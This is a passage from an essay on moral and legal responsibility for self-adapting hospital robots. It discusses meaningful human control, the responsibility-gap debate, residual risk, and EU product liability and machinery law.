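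The reasons that count for tracking may be those of designers or lawmakers rather than of whoever is nearest, so a robot that doesn't hurry for an impatient porter can still meet the condition. Meeting it doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't follow the laws of war, and it does what he wants, the attack is under human control and he is guilty of it.

The second condition, tracing, is about people. At least one person who designs, runs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects. In the hospital, the position might look like this:

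| Person | Understands what the robot can do and cause? | Understands that others may hold her or him responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer at the firm | Yes, she has seen similar robots cut corners | No, she assumes that the hospital supervises it |
| Hospital manager | No, he thinks it always keeps clear of patients | Yes, he signed for it |
| Night nurse | No, she has had no training | No, she thinks the robot is the technician's job |
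| Technician | Only if he studies its reports of what it has learned | Only if the hospital has made this his duty |

The engineer and the manager each meet only one of the two conditions for tracing, so it fails unless the technician meets both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a military version of this failure, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. Training and clear duties are part of the remedy, because tracing is also meant to ensure that someone is able and willing to prevent harm.

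Meaningful control doesn't require a person to approve every action, and approval may not be enough to establish it. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control, even though the machine acts only after she presses it. A night nurse who approved each of the robot's changes without understanding any of them would be in the same position, so referring changes to her would not by itself satisfy tracing.

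Self-adaptation can also undo both conditions after the makers have met them. The robot may start slowing down for bright lights instead of patients, and a technician who understood it in January may not understand it in June. The makers and the hospital would have to repeat the tests and training as the robot changed.

### Breeding makes tracing harder

Eiben and colleagues apply the two conditions to evolving robots, and add that people should be able to monitor the process the way they follow a parcel delivery. They think their proposed safeguards cover tracking "to a significant extent". Staff at a central breeding site could see whether the robots still served human interests and stop reproduction if they didn't.

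They consider the tracing condition unmet, because nobody yet understands or controls well enough how robots evolve. With second-order engineering, people may understand the breeding process without understanding the robots it produces, and it isn't clear how far they can answer for a robot that appears many generations later. The makers could record every robot's code and family tree, and research on evolving robots might eventually supply the missing knowledge.

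This judgement is rather generous about tracking. Staff who stop a bad line of robots make the whole system respond to human reasons, but only if they notice the problem in time. The judgement also relies partly on forecasts of where evolution is heading, which Eiben and colleagues say nobody can yet make. Their doubts about tracing are better founded. A family tree could show which ancestors a gripper came from, but staff couldn't learn from it that the gripper can open locked cupboards. Somebody could understand in general that breeding produces dangerous surprises and accept responsibility for them, but that understanding would be little help in deciding which robots may leave the site.

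### Is there a gap at all?

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts replies to Matthias into three groups. Some people doubt that the responsibility gap exists, some think it exists but is no great worry, and some think it is worrying. The last group includes both optimists and pessimists about dealing with it.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, belongs to the first group. He rejects the assumption that AI has created a responsibility gap, which pessimists who want to halt AI share with optimists who want to bridge the gap. In his view, moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can cope with new kinds of machine. In an interview with John Danaher for Philosophical Disquisitions, *Is There A Techno-Responsibility Gap?*, he separates three things people do when they hold someone responsible: attribute an action to them, ask them for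 an explanation, and hold them to account.

After the accident, the patient's family could ask the firm why its robot turned like that, and the hospital could demand a correction and switch suppliers if it didn't get one. Neither would first have to find someone who foresaw the turn. People already treat companies and dog owners this way. Some philosophers think such cases have too many responsible people, since designers, managers, buyers and regulators all contributed.

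Choosing somebody to hold to account is a good answer to the fear that there will be nobody to turn to. It is a weaker answer to Matthias's concern about justice, because being chosen doesn't make a person deserve blame. A hospital could discipline the night nurse, for example, whether or not she was at fault. Listing many contributors doesn't resolve the concern either, if each of them did a small thing that was reasonable at the time.

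Deniers of the gap can also point to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but he is to blame because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Somebody who settles an important question by tossing a coin is likewise responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use both cases to explain tracing. In the same way, the robot's makers couldn't control the wide turn, but they chose to sell a machine that would learn things they couldn't predict. Vallor and Bekey say that nobody could have prevented an error of this kind "except by not allowing the machine to act and learn in society", but the makers could have done that by not releasing it.

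Matthias partly accepted this, conceding in another footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. But he called that a different point, and added that there might have been no safer kind of lift to sell. He may have been right about a lift in a 90-floor tower, but the hospital could have bought a robot that doesn't learn, or kept using porters.

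Suppose the firm sells 2,000 robots and expects, from its trials, one serious injury a year for every 1,000 of them. It can't predict which patients the robots will injure or how, but it can fairly answer for choosing to accept about two serious injuries a year. That choice may have been a good one. If porters with trolleys would have injured five patients in the same period, and the firm had taken every reasonable precaution, it would be odd to call the firm guilty of the broken hip. So by appealing to the earlier decision, we can always find somebody who must justify the release, though that person may have done nothing wrong.

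Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) later divided the problem into four gaps, of which Matthias had described only one, the gap in culpability. The other three arise when nobody can explain to the people affected what happened, when nobody can give the public an account of a system that an official body uses, and when nobody feels bound to prevent the next accident. A firm that did nothing wrong can still close these three by finding out why the robot learned the turn, telling the patient and the hospital, and assigning someone to look for similar habits in the other 1,999 robots.

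### Frankenstein's other mistake

The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour centred his essay *Love Your Monsters* on makers' continuing duty to their creations. In his reading of Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein's crime was abandoning his creature, not making it. In the novel, Frankenstein flees the room soon after the creature opens its eyes, and the creature later tells him that it was good until misery made it a fiend. Latour was writing mainly about the environment, and he wanted people to care for their technologies as they care for their children, rather than regret making them.

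A duty to monitor products after sale suits self-adapting robots better than most machines, because they keep changing after they are sold. If someone at the firm had studied what the robot was learning, they would probably have noticed the wide turn weeks before the accident. Even if selling the robot was reasonable, the firm would be at fault for ignoring it afterwards.

But Latour's reading is too kind to Frankenstein, who built a very strong creature eight feet tall with no plan for what to do if it turned out badly. Care can't make every machine safe, and a maker who can't correct a robot after release ought to think harder before releasing it. Firms also sometimes go out of business while their products are still in use. A hospital that buys a robot expected to learn for ten years should ask who will look after it if the firm lasts only five.

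### Compensation without blame

The patient needs care whether or not anyone deserves blame. Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility together in 2004, but one can exist without the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge and intention, while some forms of liability require only a fairly simple causal connection. In *From coder to creator* (2009), Matthias proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility that avoids the question of whether machines have minds. Even if the robot itself were liable, someone would still have to fund the compensation.

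The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes companies pay for damage caused by defective products. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, or that the makers foresaw what the robot would do.

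A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after the product goes on sale. The firm therefore can't dismiss the wide turn as a habit unrelated to its product. But to prove a defect, the patient would still have to show that the turn made the robot less safe than people are entitled to expect.

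The patient could claim for her hip, her broken walking frame, and psychological harm that doctors recognise. The hospital couldn't use the directive to claim for a dented lift door, because the directive doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes. The manager's signature wouldn't reduce what the firm owes the patient, since no contract can limit its liability to an injured person. A mistake by the night nurse wouldn't reduce it either, although the firm might pay less if the patient was partly at fault.

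### What the makers could say in court

One of the defences in Article 11 is that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. A manufacturer can't use this defence if the defect is due to software within its control, or to a lack of updates needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A firm whose robot taught itself a dangerous turn five months after the sale therefore can't use the defence if it could have sent the robot a correction, which gives Latour's advice some legal force.

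The firm might still use the defence if it had no way to update the robot. The patient could reply that the robot was defective from the start because its makers had left it free to learn such a turn.

Another defence is closer to Matthias's argument. A firm isn't liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available when the robot went on sale or while it was under the firm's control. The test is objective, so it doesn't protect a firm that failed to look. The outcome may depend on how the court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this robot would learn this turn, but a competent engineer could have discovered that nothing prevented it from swinging into people. The second description seems better, and the defence would usually fail under it.

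Member states that already refuse this defence may continue to do so, and others may refuse it for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies this and the measure is proportionate. A government could therefore hold the makers of learning robots liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered.

A patient would find it hard to prove anything about the inside of a neural network. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence and must presume that the robot was defective if the firm refuses. The court must also presume that the robot was defective, or that the defect caused her harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. The firm can try to rebut these presumptions, so it has a reason to keep good records of what its robots learn.

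### Which robots the new rules cover

The European Union corrected the directive's starting date in May 2026, and the new rules cover products that go on sale or into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products, so two identical robots delivered a few weeks apart could fall under different rules. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product goes on sale, unless the injured person has already started proceedings. If a robot learns a dangerous behaviour in its eleventh year, a patient it injures may have no claim under the directive, unless a substantial modification has restarted the ten years.

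Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Michot and Kristensen (2026) reported in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, a memorandum dated 5 May 2026, that France and Italy had not yet done so and that the German government had published a draft bill in September 2025. They expected Germany and Italy to be on time but France to be late, because France had taken more than ten years to adopt the 1985 directive. In the meantime, they expected French courts to interpret existing law in light of the new rules.

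If the firm is insolvent, a member state may choose to compensate the patient through a special scheme. A very rich firm can treat compensation as an ordinary cost of selling robots. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that nobody can close the gap without taking on the technology giants and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". A firm that paid for the broken hip and changed nothing would leave its robots free to learn the same turn in other hospitals. Preventing that depends more on safety rules that apply before a robot goes on sale, and on whether anyone enforces them.

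## How much risk may remain, and what European law requires

Safety rules can't remove every danger from a robot that keeps learning, so somebody has to decide how much risk may remain. Van Lier and colleagues build their proposal around that decision. They argue that nobody will ever fully solve the value alignment problem (how to keep a machine's goals and actions in line with human values) for robots capable of open-ended learning. They conclude that makers should ask when the remaining failures are acceptable, as well as trying to reduce them.

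### Why a robot's values never fit perfectly

Van Lier and colleagues think it is unrealistic for makers to build robots that are moral agents, able to tell right from wrong and choose between them, partly because this may require something like consciousness. Even a robot that was a moral agent might choose values that people don't share.

The usual alternative is to give the robot values to follow. Somebody has to choose those values, and not everyone affected can take part. A short list leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values also change over time. Finally, makers may be unable to teach a robot all the assumptions and exceptions that people take for granted. Van Lier and colleagues call these challenges authority selection, value selection, genuine value change and technical realisation.

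If the hospital tells its robot only to be considerate, the robot has to determine whether that means keeping quiet or warning people as it approaches. If the hospital requires both, the rules conflict when a nurse is standing outside a sleeping patient's door.

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible in theory and in practice. Much of their argument shows only that something might go wrong, which makes full alignment unlikely rather than impossible. Disagreement between people is a stronger reason. If one patient wants a warning beep at night and her neighbour wants silence, the robot cannot satisfy both. But the proposal depends only on the weaker claim that some failures will remain, which few people dispute.

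They also point out that a robot can be closely aligned overall and still learn something unacceptable. The hospital robot could behave well on 9,999 deliveries and then leave a tray of medicines within reach of a confused patient.

### Limited, justified and open to revision

Van Lier and colleagues compare robots with playgrounds. Designers can't stop children from falling, but they can keep platforms low and the ground soft, so that serious injuries are rare. Some risk remains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises organisations to document this residual risk and compare it with a level they have agreed to tolerate. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable. Neither defines "acceptable", so van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions for acceptable risk.

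A residual risk is limited if the harm the robot can do has credible limits. Assessors should consider how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, how long it would last, and whether it is reversible. They should also check what resources the robot has and whether small risks add up. If 2,000 hospital robots each make 40 deliveries a day, they make about 29 million a year. A one-in-ten-million chance of serious injury on each delivery would then mean about three serious injuries a year.

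Whether the risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. A hospital that replaces night porters with robots may save money, while the patients who walk the corridors at night bear most of the risk. The hospital accepts that risk by buying the robots, but this doesn't make it ethically acceptable, since people sometimes accept a technology only because they lack information or alternatives.

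The assessment must also stay open to revision. As temperatures have risen, children have burned themselves on playground equipment once considered safe. Similarly, the hospital might move its hip ward onto the robot's main corridor, exposing people with walking frames to a risk it had accepted for staff.

### Four stages from the workshop to the home

To assess the risk, people need some idea of what a learning robot might do. Van Lier and colleagues compare this with living alongside animals. Nobody can predict exactly what a dog will do next, but its body, past and surroundings limit what it can do, so people can prepare. They also borrow van de Poel's idea of treating a disruptive technology as a social experiment, in which people take small, well-documented steps and can stop if necessary. Their framework has four stages.

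| Stage | What people do | With the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| System alignment | Engineers test the robot and match its appearance to its abilities | They remove painted eyes that can't see |
| Context alignment | Experts list what could go wrong in a particular setting, then accept the risk, refuse it or set conditions | They keep it away from the hip ward until it passes tests with walking frames |
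| Normative alignment | An organisation widens the robot's use gradually and phases out unwanted behaviour | It starts on one ward, where staff notice and stop the wide left turn |
| Individual alignment | Private users receive the robot, which may learn only within limits set earlier | A home version may learn where its owner keeps things, but not new ways of turning |

The advice about appearance is especially useful for robots that adapt. Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot looks human, but its joints allow movements no person could make, so people nearby may misjudge what it will do. Similarly, when the hospital robot starts driving in reverse, a patient may mistake its back for its front.

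At the second stage, the experts can also change the surroundings to suit the robot. Van Lier and colleagues would allow this only if the robot is the preferred option for a job worth doing. Otherwise, staff might have to accept extra work and new restrictions to accommodate a machine that does the job worse than they do. For private homes, the researchers take inspiration from the rules on keeping pets. Some robots would require a licence, a team could remove a robot that malfunctioned, and insurance could compensate the people it harmed.

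The last stage depends on the robot staying within the limits that people set earlier. Van Lier and colleagues don't explain how to enforce those limits, so makers would still need something like a runtime monitor. They also leave open who would oversee the stages and what legislation would make firms follow them. They accept that the experts will miss some possible failures.

### Who decides, and can a rare death be acceptable?

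Choosing who judges the risk raises the challenge of authority selection again. The experts at the second stage include practitioners, regulators, social scientists, ethicists and "other stakeholders". Patients could presumably join as other stakeholders, but someone on a ward for four nights is unlikely to sit on a committee. Revising the assessment helps when values change, but it doesn't settle whose values count.

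Van Lier and colleagues compare the process with testing a new medicine. Participants in a medicine trial normally agree to take part first, whereas the patient with the walking frame can't easily avoid the corridor. The hospital could partly make up for this by giving a patients' representative the power to stop the trial.

Rare but irreversible harm is harder to judge. Van Lier and colleagues write that a low probability "does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable". They probably mean that a low probability isn't enough by itself, but they give no rule for deciding what would be enough. A strict reading would ban the hospital robot, because a frail patient may never recover from a broken hip. It would also close every playground, which they don't want, since a child can die in a fall from even a low platform.

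Their third condition suggests a partial answer. A broken hip may be irreversible for the patient, but the hospital can still withdraw the robot before it injures anyone else. This risk could be acceptable if porters would injure more people and if the hospital treats the patients fairly. The situation would be different if robots began to reproduce outside their breeding site and nobody could recall them. People could then no longer act on a revised assessment, which is a good reason to forbid such robots even if an escape is unlikely.

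### What a learning machine may change

European law also sets some limits, through the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023), which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. The regulation doesn't use the word "robot", but Mahler explains in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024) that robots will generally meet its definition of machinery.

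The regulation excludes weapons, most road vehicles, seagoing vessels, and machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. It therefore wouldn't cover most existing experiments with evolving robots. A firm that bred robots for its own warehouse would probably have to comply, because firms that make machines for their own use count as manufacturers.

Before selling a learning robot, the manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from how it intends the robot's behaviour to evolve. For example, a firm that rewards its robot for quick deliveries can foresee that the robot may take unsafe shortcuts. The manufacturer can't assess hazards that nobody foresees, but section 1.2.1 of Annex III also limits what the robot may do, whatever it learns.

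Under that section, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Its maker must also prevent the machine and its operators from changing its settings or rules, even during learning, in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. The section does not require referral, so the hospital robot may change its own behaviour within these limits.

| What the robot learns | Is it within the task and movement space? | Could it be hazardous? |
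|---|---|---|
| To crawl in reverse on a bent wheel | Yes, it makes the same delivery along the same corridor | Perhaps not, if the makers have tested the crawl |
| To swing its rear wide on left turns | Yes, unless the makers specified a distance from people | Yes, it can knock a patient over |
| To push open the door of a closed ward | No | Yes, somebody may be behind the door |
| To assume that its brakes are stronger | Yes | Yes, its monitor may let it drive too fast |

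Limiting the robot's task and movement space might not have prevented the broken hip, because the robot was making an ordinary delivery in a corridor where it was allowed to be. The ban on hazardous changes would cover the wide turn, but a person or the software would have to recognise the turn as hazardous before the accident.

The ban is also hard to interpret. Almost any new movement by a 60-kilogram robot could hurt somebody in some circumstances, so a very strict reading would prevent nearly all learning in use. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the maker to come as close to it as possible. This makes the ban more workable but leaves a lot to the judgement of makers, standards bodies and courts.

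### Records, corrections and outside assessors

A self-evolving machine must be able to record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the maker must ensure that the data are kept for one year. After the patient's fall, the records might show that the speed monitor had correctly approved half a metre per second, but contain nothing about how the separate driving controller had learned to turn so widely. If the robot had learned the turn 14 months earlier, any safety data from that time might also be gone.

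These records serve only to show a national authority, when it makes a reasoned request, that the machine meets the safety requirements. Mahler notes that other laws may still require firms to disclose the records, which could help an injured patient seeking compensation.

It must also be possible to correct the machine "at all times" to keep it safe. This is a design requirement, so the hospital doesn't break it if the technician is asleep. A stop button would end the wide turn for one night, but the robot would still have the habit in the morning. Since engineers can't easily delete one habit from a neural network, the makers could store the last tested controller and let staff switch back to it. They should store it on the robot, which may lose its wireless connection in a lift. Under a separate rule, the failure of a wireless control connection must not create a hazardous situation.

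Annex I requires stricter assessment for machine-learning systems that have self-evolving behaviour and ensure safety functions. Mahler explains that an independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess them. If the hospital robot used a learning program to detect people and trigger the brakes, a notified body would have to assess that program. A fixed speed monitor would not fall into this category.

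The requirement gives makers a good reason not to build learning into safety functions. But it covers only the systems that ensure safety, and the robot learned its wide turn in the controller that drives it. If that controller doesn't count as ensuring a safety function, the notified body may never examine the part of the robot that caused the accident.

The regulation also requires a national authority to act if it finds that a machine turns out to be dangerous even though it meets the safety requirements. The authority must make the firm correct, withdraw or recall the product, and the firm must then take corrective action for every such machine it has sold in the European Union. Authorities can already use this power against machines sold under the old directive.

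Of van Lier and colleagues' conditions, European law does most to meet those on limiting risk and keeping decisions open to revision. It does less to ensure that makers justify the risk to the people exposed to it. The maker must tell users about residual risks, but here the user is the hospital, so the patient with the walking frame may never hear about them.

### Who defines the robot's task?

Mahler thinks the Machinery Regulation offers more guidance on robots than some critics claim, but he doubts that a maker can define a robot's task and movement space in advance. Users often decide what a robot does and where it goes, and they change their minds. A software update or a new arm may also require a wider range of action. He leaves these problems to future technical standards.

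The hospital robot's makers could define its space by tested conditions, such as a minimum corridor width and a maximum slope, and let the hospital choose any route that meets them. Defining the space as "indoor corridors" would hardly limit it. If the makers list every corridor by name, the hospital may need their help whenever it moves a ward.

The regulation is also vague about supervision. According to Mahler, it requires that a supervisor be able to stop autonomous mobile machines, start them or move them to a safe state remotely. But it doesn't specify when somebody must supervise the machine or how the hospital should staff the job. A maker could therefore supply a good supervision screen that nobody watches at night. Mahler explains that the regulation leaves these questions open because it mainly governs products as they enter the market, while manuals and other rules have to govern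 their use.

He also finds it odd that a self-evolving robot must, where relevant, explain its planned actions to its "operators", since an autonomous machine may not have anyone operating it in the usual sense. The regulation's definition of an operator includes people who adjust, maintain or clean a machine, so the technician would count, but the patient wouldn't, even though she has the most urgent need to know which way the robot is about to turn. A more general rule on responding to people might help her.

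Despite these gaps, Mahler would see how the present laws work before adding more, rather than pass one comprehensive law on robots. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control. His approach resembles the gradual one of van Lier and colleagues, except that firms could be selling robots while the laws are being tested.

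### Does a frozen model evolve?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term seems clearly to cover a robot that keeps learning after sale, but it is less clear whether it covers the many machines whose models learned during development and then stopped. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that these frozen models count too, because the risk comes from learned behaviour that is hard to predict, whether or not the learning continues. Intertek would benefit from a broad definition, because more makers would need its services.

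The regulation's wording fits a narrower definition better. It requires makers to consider hazards that arise as a machine's behaviour evolves during its life, and a frozen model doesn't evolve after sale. Mahler likewise describes self-evolving machines as ones that learn from experience, though he doesn't discuss frozen models directly. But the reasons for the stricter rules support Intertek's reading. Mahler quotes a recital that justifies them by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen neural network can be just as opaque as one that is still learning.

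The hospital robot is self-evolving under either definition because its driving controller keeps learning. The dispute matters more for a robot whose only learned part is a program for detecting people that no longer learns. Under Intertek's reading, a notified body would have to assess that program. Under the narrower definition, the program wouldn't count as self-evolving, although other rules for safety devices could still apply. A maker who isn't sure should probably plan for the stricter rules, since failing to detect a wheelchair is just as dangerous whether or not the program is still learning.

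### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

When Mahler wrote in 2024, a learning safety component that needed a third-party assessment under the Machinery Regulation would also count as high-risk under the AI Act. He pointed out that the two laws required different records, with safety data kept for one year under the Machinery Regulation and event logs for at least six months under the AI Act.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this arrangement in July 2026. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under each law. Until machinery standards for AI are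 available, they can rely on standards developed for the AI Act.

Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament had also wanted to exempt other regulated products, including toys and medical devices, and that the dispute nearly derailed the negotiations. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), written just after the provisional deal, says that medical devices received a more limited concession than machinery. This probably doesn't affect a robot that carries linen and medicines, but it could affect one that gives injections.

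In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to the change. It imagines a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake, leaving no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. It warns that machinery could lack specific AI safeguards until 2028, and that technical standards can't create protections that are missing from the law.

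The warning about a gap is partly right. The Machinery Regulation already has rules for self-evolving machines, but if the forklift's model is frozen and the narrower definition is correct, its maker may not have to record the AI's safety decisions. Moving machinery out of the AI Act was not the only cause of the delay. The Omnibus also postponed the Act's requirements for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, so they wouldn't have protected the worker before then even if machinery had stayed in the Act.

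The confederation's concern about what happens afterwards is stronger. The law requires the Commission to provide protection consistent with the AI Act, including its rules on risk management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. But if the Commission is late or leaves something out, the AI Act's high-risk requirements won't automatically apply to machinery.

The Commission must also carry over the requirement that residual risk be judged acceptable. Unless it defines "acceptable" more clearly than the AI Act does, the makers of learning robots will still make much of that judgement themselves.
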